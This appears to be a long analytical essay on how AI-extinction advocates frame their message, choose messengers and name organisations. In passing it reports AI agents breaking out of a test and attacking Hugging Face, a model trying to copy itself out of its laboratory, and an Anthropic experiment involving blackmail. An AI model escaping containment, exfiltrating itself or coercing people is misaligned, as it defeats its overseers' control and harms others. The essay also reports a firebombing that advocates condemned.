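Advocates who prefer to start with present harms don't usually think people are incapable of imagining extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First says people are feeling the loss of jobs and privacy now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

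John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, cares mostly about extinction but says advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a data centre is going up behind the local school. No one knows what the teenager does on ChatGPT, and the eldest child wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman would start with whichever of these the family already worries about.

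The campaign then has to show the family how that worry connects to extinction. McCoy argues that the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres all come from unaccountable billionaires who want more power. Losing control to machines then looks like the next stage of losing control to companies. If firms replace workers and then managers with AI, and governments later replace officials, people may have little say in how the world is run, even if no machine ever rebels.

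Some present harms lead to the topic of extinction much more naturally than others. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself shows that its developers can't fully control what they have built, and the developers of stronger systems have the same problem. A data centre's water use doesn't illustrate that problem. A campaign that plans to raise extinction later should therefore choose a harm that helps explain the larger danger, even if another harm polls slightly better.

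A campaign that begins with present harms will also lose people when it turns to extinction. Suppose a plain warning brings in 100 people who want to prevent extinction, while a message about jobs brings in 400 people who want to protect jobs. If the aim is to prevent extinction, the jobs message does better only if more than a quarter of the 400 come to share that aim. None of the message tests measured how many people do.

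### What happened when PauseAI tried it?

In a comment under Soares's essay, a PauseAI organiser replied from experience to a newcomer who wanted campaigns to begin with jobs and deepfakes. The organiser had once believed that anyone who supported a pause, for whatever reason, would eventually come to share the concern about extinction, just as the organiser thought people who become vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral arguments too. The organiser gave up this belief about supporters of a pause after about a year of soul-searching at PauseAI.

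PauseAI had found it harder than expected to recruit people on other grounds. The administrators of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with about 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. A few media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. PauseAI won nothing it could build on, and the organiser came to think victories on copyright would have taken the movement in the wrong direction anyway.

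The organiser now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does, including protests about topical matters. When PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments from an international summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and even a comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

This is one person's account, and the organiser doesn't know why the artists failed to respond. It also doesn't test the original idea that recruits would come round to PauseAI's view, because PauseAI attracted too few of them. Perhaps the artists wanted payment for work that companies had already copied, which a pause on future systems wouldn't give them. If so, a campaign offering a remedy that fit their complaint might have done well.

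PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has taken the opposite approach and welcomed people who want a pause for any reason, including artists worried about copyright and actors who want to protect their digital likenesses. It could test the idea the organiser abandoned by counting how many of those members later came to worry about extinction.

### When does one law serve both purposes?

A campaign on present harms alone doesn't need to change its supporters' minds about extinction, provided that the law they win also reduces that danger. One such law could require AI companies to tell a regulator within days whenever one of their systems caused serious harm or nearly did. Parents might support it because of chatbots that encourage suicide. Someone who fears extinction would support it because the regulator would also hear about agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.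 Both groups would get inspectors with the power to demand records.

The law's definitions would determine whether it served both groups. If it counted only injuries to customers, a company could keep quiet about a model that tried and failed to copy itself out of the laboratory. If it covered only products on sale, it would not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were taking part in an internal test. A campaign that never mentions these dangers may include nobody who notices that the law omits them.

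Limits on one harmful use are different. A ban on making sexual images of real people without their consent would protect many women from humiliation, and is worth having for that reason. But it wouldn't affect how powerful AI systems become or whether their developers can control them. A company could comply by adding a filter and still train its next model. One way to tell the two kinds of law apart is to ask whether the law would restrain a company whose new system was dangerous but hadn't yet hurt anyone.

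Mild laws that do concern dangerous systems are harder to judge, and advocates still argue about California's bill SB 1047. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and to give the rules some force. The legislature passed a weakened version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived.

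Soares drew the opposite lesson in his essay for MIRI. He pointed to Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who talked about AI regulation as something that would help China or entrench the biggest companies. He thinks they saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry because it looked like one. People who thought everyone might die would hardly ask for an annual report, he argues, and listeners can sense the mismatch. He accepts that the veto is consistent with either interpretation.

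Shlegeris defended the bill in the discussion that followed. He thought the bill itself would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, and that a tougher version would only have been easier to attack. He couldn't think of anyone who opposed the bill but would have supported the tougher version. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, one that directly addressed extinction. He remembered saying at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this memory might be hindsight.

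Shlegeris judged the bill mainly by what it would make companies do, while Soares also considered what politicians would learn from it about the size of the problem. Shlegeris seems right about this vote, since Soares himself thought a blunter bill was less likely to pass. Soares's worry matters more over several years, because if legislators come to believe that annual reports have dealt with the danger, advocates will find it harder to ask for more later.

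### What does a coalition gain, and what can it lose?

Present harms bring in allies who disagree about nearly everything else. At the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026, nearly 300 people heard the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and then Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) described new pressure on Washington to act, and *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (CBS News, 2026) described the issue as gaining bipartisan momentum.

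Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies but little else. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill the following week to permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. He also hoped that Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers." He wanted to curb the exchange of chips and knowledge with China and remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Rival powers have signed arms treaties before, so a government could in principle do what both men want, but expelling Chinese researchers would make it hard to win the trust that a treaty with China would need.

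A conservative who has fought Sanders on health care and climate policy expected this kind of split. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he shares almost all of Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies, but suspects they would "quickly diverge on the solutions". He also complains that Sanders had so far said only that Congress must act.

Both those who open with extinction and those who begin with present harms could claim Sanders as a success. In November 2025 he discussed unemployment, chatbot companions and robot armies with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and said the struggle was over who controls AI and who benefits from it (The Georgetown Voice, *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had*, 2025). Three months later he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices, and by September he wanted a permanent ban. His interest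 in workers and billionaires may have led him to worry about extinction, or Yudkowsky and Soares may have persuaded him by being blunt about it.

Transformer's argument for a broad movement is mainly about power. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Advocates can't match that money, so they need voters, workers and customers. McCoy adds that people already harmed by AI will fight hardest. Politicians sometimes ask for such a movement too. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the campaigners but said she needed more public support.

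The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a popular movement could end up dropping extinction from its message. He says data centre moratoriums and child safety bills draw crowds but don't necessarily make good policy. He argues that the advocates' real assets are the credibility of their experts and a public that already vaguely favours regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. McCoy calls this attitude "anti-politics". He says Congress will eventually pass AI legislation, and whichever groups have organised will shape it.

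Events in the week of the assembly gave Leicht some support. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Meanwhile, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which its supporters designed to shield households from the energy costs of new data centres. Voters who were angry about their bills could count that as a victory and stop campaigning. But a campaign focused on extinction hadn't won a federal ban either. The Act shows where a broad movement's efforts can go, but it doesn't show that a narrow movement would have achieved more.

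A coalition with many reasons and one demand is probably less likely to drift than one with many demands. Maxime Fournes makes a similar point about his own organisation, PauseAI, arguing that politicians find it much harder to capture a movement built around a single clear demand. The Future of Life Institute published 33 Pro-Human principles in March. A legislator can adopt the five easiest and claim to be an ally, but she can't support only part of a demand for a pause.

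A single demand may also keep away people whose problem it doesn't solve, as PauseAI found with the artists. The safest partners for a campaign against extinction are therefore groups whose own grievance the demand would relieve. For example, a union that fears much more capable systems gains directly if nobody builds them.

### What does alarm cost?

Frightened people may give up. The newcomer whom the PauseAI organiser answered was a biomedicine graduate who began reading about AI after the 2023 letter on extinction, and who wrote of "blood chilling dread" at the headlines. The newcomer thought that ordinary people lose interest once they decide nothing they do will matter, and that more warnings, pickets and cold calls only tire them. A PauseAI volunteer replied that, despite being very bad at organising, they had started a local chapter and had some effect on a federal representative's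 office. Sherman also thinks the main task is to persuade people that they can make a difference. Johanna's finding that a hopeful article made readers more likely to believe regulation would work fits this view, but nobody has measured how many people despair after a warning about AI.

Alarm can also damage advocates' credibility, especially if they attach a date to it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster's figure is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger. The forecaster says there is a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and 2030 passes without one. The listener should then think there is only a 9% chance that the figure was right. If the forecast had been 10%, that chance would fall only from 50% to 47%. Real listeners may be harsher and remember both forecasts as wrong.

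*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by giving no date. But the public can't check an undated claim until it is too late, so the claim gives doubtful listeners no new reason to believe it.

Other people's false alarms also make advocates' warnings harder to believe. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people dismiss claims that would change everything and aren't obviously true. This habit often serves them well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and the disaster never came. But the habit also left countries unprepared for COVID-19 while the virus was still confined to China. He suggests that advocates spend less time on why AI is dangerous and more on why it should be an exception to a sensible habit.

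The most serious downside is violence. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

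The Center for AI Safety had already faced a smaller version of the problem. It hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

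Sherman also advocates side roads, so starting with present harms doesn't prevent this kind of language. Many of the people who cheered online for the attack on Altman's house seemed angry at rich executives in general rather than afraid of superintelligence. A campaign that replaces "everyone will die" with "billionaires are taking everything from you" could inflame someone just as easily.

Transformer answers that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence we might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That is plausible, but if the reports about the arrested man are correct, two years of contact with an organised group didn't stop him.

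When advocates speak plainly, their argument can seem to permit violence by individuals. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that governments would enforce with military strikes on data centres if all else failed, and a reader may wonder why private citizens should wait for governments to act. Plain-speaking advocates therefore have a particular duty to answer that question before anyone asks it. Burning down one company's office would leave every other company free to continue, make the public sympathise with the victims, and make governments less willing to listen to people who want the treaty.

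## Who should deliver the message?

A warning about extinction could come from a scientist, a chief executive, an employee who has just resigned, a pastor or a YouTube presenter, and listeners have different reasons to believe or doubt each of them. Research on other subjects shows that the speaker matters, at least at first, but very little research has examined this for AI.

### What makes a speaker believable?

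Listeners judge whether a speaker knows the subject and, separately, whether he has a motive to mislead them. The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces this distinction to Aristotle. An AI company's chief scientist clearly knows the subject but may be trying to sell something. A worried parent doesn't have that motive, but may not know how a chatbot works.

A speaker can gain trust by arguing against his own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly describes a 1966 study in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. An AI executive who asks for regulation may seem to be doing the same, but only to listeners who think regulation would cost him money. Others may suspect that he is advertising how powerful his product is, or that he wants rules his smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

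In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, the classic experiment on credibility, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students four short articles and varied only the name at the end of each. For example, some students read that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, while others read the same text under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. With a trusted source, a net 23.0% of responses moved towards the article's view, compared with 6.6% for a distrusted one. The students learned the same number of facts either way.

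Four weeks later the gap had gone, with a net change from the students' original opinions of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. The main analysis covered only 61 students. Every article they read had a source, so the experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so.

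The gap may not close for well-known AI advocates. Hovland and Weiss expected people to keep remembering who made an argument when they strongly associate that speaker with the position. Someone who remembers the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may well also remember Yudkowsky and what they think of him.

Later studies support the immediate effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which credible sources changed attitudes, measured straight after the message, by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations more than less credible ones did, a small to moderate effect.

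How much the speaker matters also depends on the listener. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, told some participants that they would later discuss the topic of a persuasive message. Six arguments persuaded them more than two did, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by a likeable speaker than by an unlikeable one. A legislator's aide who has to draft a bill may therefore care mostly about the argument, while someone scrolling through videos may care more about the presenter.

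### Does the speaker matter when the subject is AI?

In the largest relevant experiment, a message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a news outlet. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news, bad news or nothing about AI's effect on the environment. On a scale from -100 to 100, the bad news lowered people's expectations by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The speaker made a detectable difference to only one of many outcomes, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge.

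This doesn't show that any speaker will do. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both groups could attribute the findings to scientists. The experiment also included no activist, executive or politician. And people don't need to trust a speaker much to believe that data centres use electricity. A claim that everyone might die is harder to check, so the speaker may matter more.

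Wilson also tested whether it helps to mention that experts are worried, in a pilot with 100 people. One of the four texts listed experts' warnings, and the other three explained the danger in different ways. The differences in results between the texts could easily have been due to chance. With about 25 readers per text, the pilot could have detected only a large difference. Engagious found in its focus groups that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals more than conservatives.

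In surveys, people trust scientists and independent experts more than governments and companies. Fathom (2025) found that 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government. People who trust experts to govern AI may not believe their warnings, though. In a 2025 study reported by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their views of AI scientists were also less politically divided, which is useful to a campaign that needs votes from both parties.

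### What did the open letters ask for?

Advocates have mostly used scientists and company leaders as messengers by collecting their signatures. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. Elon Musk signed too, but *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that other leaders of AI companies generally didn't. The laboratories did not pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter, which was some evidence that he had wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up.

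*Why They're Worried* (2023), which is based on interviews with experts who signed the letter, found that a few agreed with its focus on existential risk, but many were far more concerned about present problems. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist in the second group, valued the letter as a public statement by technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. A campaign therefore overstates its support if it counts every expert who signed as someone who fears extinction.

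The Center for AI Safety avoided this problem in May 2023 by asking people to sign a single sentence about extinction. TIME reported that the signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other scientists and experts. They called the risk a global priority but didn't ask for any law or restriction. The statement received wide coverage, though Wilson thinks the subject then mostly dropped out of major media. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on AI and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Governments were already under pressure to respond to ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how much the statement contributed.

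In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. No government has adopted such a ban. Bernie Sanders later promised a bill for a permanent one, though not necessarily because of the statement.

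Company leaders readily signed statements that asked for nothing specific, but most did not sign statements that would have restricted them. An organiser therefore has to choose between making a strong demand and getting signatures from the people it would restrict.

### Do employees warn against their own interest?

More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also recruiters and sales staff, so not every signatory was an expert on the technology.

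The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had written about weirdness points 12 years earlier and now works on AI policy, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

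News coverage sometimes went further than the statement. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), was misleading, although some signatories would have agreed with it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Others were much more doubtful. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

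The statement was not a revolt by staff against their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI also published its own supportive statement, which is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The companies also had a commercial reason to like the idea, since each would lose much less ground by slowing down if its rivals had to slow down too.

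The employees may have been sincere, but their signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than a costly act would be. Suppose that 60% of worried employees and 30% of unworried ones would sign a statement their employer supports. A signature then only doubles the odds that an employee is worried. If 2% of worried employees and 0.1% of unworried ones would give up their shares to speak out, doing so multiplies the odds by 20. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic in September, before his equity vested, was a stronger signal than his signature on the July statement.

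A speaker who makes a sacrifice to give a warning shows that he believes it, but he can still be wrong. A former employee also gradually loses touch with what the company is building, and his old employer may be able to stop him from describing it. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, as The Hill reported. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, which protected them but made it harder for readers to judge their expertise and motives.

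The July statement did give politicians something to cite. A week later, Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He mentioned both warnings from "the people building them" and the recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only a week before the statement, so nobody can separate the effect of the signatures from that of the news.

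### What can politicians and religious leaders add?

Only politicians can turn a warning into a law. In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). But the public doesn't much trust either party on AI, and a warning from one side can make the other suspicious. A campaign should probably look for a politician whose own supporters don't expect the warning. For example, Bannon could do more than Sanders to persuade a Trump voter, though no one has measured this for AI.

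Religious leaders may reach people who distrust both scientists and politicians. The Ad Council's *2021 Trusted Messengers Study* found that 40% of Americans trusted religious leaders for information on social issues, compared with 51% for scientists. The survey wasn't about AI, and a national average is weak evidence of how a congregation regards its own pastor. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the October 2025 statement. Pope Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because of the challenge AI poses to human dignity, justice and labour. A priest can speak with more authority about dignity than about how a neural network might deceive its developers.

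The most trusted people in the Ad Council survey were spouses and partners, at 72%, followed by close family. A campaign can reach people through these relationships by giving supporters a short explanation to repeat at home.

### Why are campaigns paying video creators?

For about ten years, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that some groups had begun to pay or sponsor online creators to reach the general public. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentioned a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

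The article contains several large viewing figures, and only some of them belong to ControlAI's campaign.

| What people watched | Views | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 | ControlAI |
| One YouTube collaboration, 2025 | 1.6 million | A creator whom ControlAI paid |
| One episode of the science show SciShow | 1.8 million | Hank Green's channel, with ControlAI as sponsor |
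| Trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million | The film's makers |
| A video about an Anthropic experiment | 10 million | Drew Spartz's channel, Species |

The SciShow episode got more than 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's channel combined, which is a good reason to work with creators if the aim is to be seen. But view counts don't measure how much of the video people watched, whether they already agreed with it, or whether they believed it. The episode would have produced 1,800 letters to legislators if one view in a thousand led to a letter, but only about two if the rate was one in a million.

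The Species video shows that a video's view count may have little to do with its argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it flopped at first but became a hit after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper. The new title got people to click, but it couldn't have strengthened the evidence, and viewers who felt tricked by it may have trusted the rest of the video less.

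The small Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, at least measured a change in belief, which view counts don't. A sponsor could get stronger evidence by paying people to watch an episode, randomly assigning them either the sponsored one or an unrelated one from the same channel, and questioning them a month later. The delay matters because Hovland and Weiss found that a trusted source's advantage over an untrusted one had disappeared by then. A creator whom people watch every week might keep that advantage longer.

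Payment also affects how viewers judge motive, so they should know about it. Green has told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes the opposite view seriously. Knowing this, viewers can understand a sponsored episode on his channel as an introduction to someone else's argument, but they may mistake it for his own warning if they don't know it was sponsored.

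Disclosing that a message was paid for probably makes it less persuasive. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested a different kind of disclosure by telling some of 1,500 people that AI had written a public health message. Those told at the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of it, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. If the same holds for payment, a sponsor who stays hidden gets a more persuasive video but risks the reputation of the whole campaign.

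That risk is large for AI safety groups because their opponents are already looking into their funding. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A group can answer him more easily if every video names its sponsor at the beginning and the contract lets the creator disagree. It should also publish conditions such as Frame's 60% rule. Separately, the group has to choose which name viewers see on the sponsorship notice.

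### Are the speakers too much alike?

Many of the best-known people who warn about extinction are white men with technical backgrounds. Some advocates worry that this leads others to think the danger concerns only people like them. The usual reply is that women are at least as worried about AI as men. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans, 51% of women called AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 45% of men (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Earlier surveys also found women more supportive of regulation and of a pause.

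This is good evidence against the strong claim that women ignore the danger because men describe it. It can't rule out a weaker version. Women might be more worried than men for other reasons, such as a greater wariness of new technology, which also appears in Pew's surveys on brain chips. Perhaps 51% of women are worried now and 56% would be if they had heard the warnings from women. The survey data can't settle this, because most of the speakers were men. Many respondents may not have heard of these speakers.

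The survey also measured perceptions of risk to society in general. A woman can think AI is very risky because of fake pornography and still dismiss a warning about extinction. Or she might accept the warning but decide that a meeting full of young male programmers isn't for her. A comparison of men and women also doesn't measure the effects of race, class, religion or accent.

Advocates shouldn't assume that speakers who resemble their audience are more persuasive. *Literature Review*, a summary of persuasion research, quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who wrote that people like speakers who share their attitudes, but that this may or may not make the speakers more persuasive.

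An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have several women and several men record the same two-minute warning, so that one unusually charming speaker couldn't decide the result, and randomly assign each viewer to one recording. They would then test whether the speaker's sex affects women's support for a law more than men's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between those effects, they would need about 12,500 viewers. They should also invite viewers to a local meeting and record who comes, since similarity to the speaker may affect joining more than belief.

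People can't be persuaded by a speaker they never see, so campaigns already have one reason to look for different speakers, whatever such an experiment finds. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London, makes videos about AI and work. She says her audience is about 70% women and includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora who might not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement.

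## Should the campaign have its own organisation and name?

A campaign's sponsorship notices can name an established organisation with a public record or a new one with a single purpose and no history. Advocates have been renaming organisations and founding new ones for more than a decade. Some of these changes cleared up confusion, but in 2026 a new name did little to protect campaigns from attacks on their founders and funders.

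### What is separation supposed to do?

Suppose an institute that holds conferences on immortality also wants a law on AI testing. If it starts a separate campaign for the law, a senator can back the campaign without answering questions about immortality. Donors and volunteers know what they are supporting, and a Catholic teacher can join without accepting the institute's other views.

How well this works depends on how separate the campaign really is.

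- A new name changes only what people see first.
- A new legal body has its own board and accounts, though the same people may control both organisations.
- An independent organisation has staff who don't answer to the old one, and enough money of its own to survive a public quarrel with it.

Two groups that insiders consider separate may look like one to outsiders. In *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?* (2011), a LessWrong contributor worried that somebody influential might portray the site and the Singularity Institute (SIAI) as a cult, and proposed several defences, including detaching LessWrong from the Institute and making the Institute's finances easy to find. Some readers thought the two were already separate enough, since most people who wrote on LessWrong had nothing to do with the Institute. The contributor replied that the two websites linked to each other,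 that LessWrong carried appeals for donations, and that the Institute's own site described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment".

### Why did the Singularity Institute change its name?

A potential supporter once sent the Institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether the group was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, replied with a critique of Ray Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change. The Institute used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which machines design smarter and smarter machines, and its argument didn't depend on Kurzweil's curves. But by then most people understood the word as he did.

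*Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) recounts this episode and asks LessWrong readers for ideas. It offers four of its own: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute (after the statistician who first described an intelligence explosion), Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Other groups now use the first name and a shorter version of the last.

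One reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name. Another asked whether that academic would have been any more impressed after reading further, since many of the Institute's premises sounded stranger than the singularity. A new name can get a sceptic to open the summary, but the summary still has to be convincing. A third reader suggested leaving the Institute to run the Singularity Summit and moving most of the staff to a new organisation for AI risk. But the Summit brought in much of the Institute's revenue, which the new organisation would have had to do without.

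The 2012 request said that the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year. The name changed sooner because the Institute agreed to give it up when Singularity University bought the Summit that December. MIRI explained in its announcement that this was meant to stop people confusing the two organisations, which they had done constantly. When one staff member told a contact about the sale, the emailed reply began by congratulating him, in effect, on having acquired the Summit.

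The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Its market research found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also warned that the Institute's activities might change, so its name should be very general. Some supporters would complain that "MIRI" explained nothing, but the Institute considered this an advantage. A name that suits potential hires may still mean nothing to voters.

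The change removed a word that had led researchers to argue with Kurzweil instead of the Institute. It is much harder to say whether it made anyone take AI risk more seriously, because at about the same time the Institute also gave up the Summit, passed its training in clear thinking to another organisation and concentrated on technical research. The Institute's 2010 critic had objected mainly to what its staff said, which a new name could not fix.

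MIRI has since moved from research to public campaigning without needing a new name. The researchers' advice to choose a general name has held up fairly well, although "Research Institute" no longer describes most of MIRI's work.

### Which words should a name leave out?

The Foundational Research Institute, which works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. Its staff had come to see the old name as confusing and grandiose for a small group, and "Institute" is a protected term in Britain, where they had just moved. To choose the new name, they listed the qualities they wanted, collected more than 600 ideas, and decided to leave out the word "suffering".

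The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) reported that academics and other outsiders tended to associate that word with direct charity or with activism on near-term problems, so it put the word in its tagline and mission statement instead. That seems a fair compromise, because visitors to the website still learn the group's purpose almost at once.

The group also stopped using the name Effective Altruism Foundation in public, partly because people could confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism. It kept the name for its legal entities to save effort, so anyone who looked up the accounts would still find it. It explained this in the same announcement, but a group that makes such a change without explaining it risks seeming secretive.

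### Can an organisation be neutral if its leaders aren't?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over the training that the Singularity Institute gave up, and taught methods of clear thinking in workshops. Its founders incorporated it separately in 2011, though co-founder Anna Salamon later recalled that the first workshops of 2012 were still legally part of the Institute.

Separation brought in people whom AI risk would have put off. One person who had enjoyed a workshop in May said part of the attraction was that CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", since the two shared staff and offices. This participant doubted much of MIRI's work, found AI safety socially embarrassing, and most feared the reaction "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who didn't help create it.

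On 3 December 2016, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* announced that CFAR would aim its work at the relatively few people tackling existential risk. CFAR thought AI safety efforts suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a lack of supporters.

Some objectors agreed that AI was incredibly important and wanted CFAR to stay neutral for that reason, because a neutral organisation would attract more varied people. One reader summed up the old route as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk." A donor who worked as a lawyer on homelessness argued instead that if CFAR's staff spent their working and social lives with people who put AI first, they would be tempted to teach only methods of reasoning that led to the same conclusion.

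One participant proposed a new organisation to improve thinking about AI, while CFAR would keep teaching everyone else under its existing name, which was worth more in that work. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff to run a good second organisation, and CFAR still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget. A small spin-off was to take no position on AI but start under CFAR's auspices.

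A supporter of the change argued that CFAR's apparent neutrality hurt insiders too, because people who wanted to work together on AI safety couldn't rely on everyone there sharing that aim. The ambiguity had also cost CFAR money. One donor had held back for years because he suspected that it wasn't really neutral. He now stopped giving altogether, but offered to fund a neutral successor more generously.

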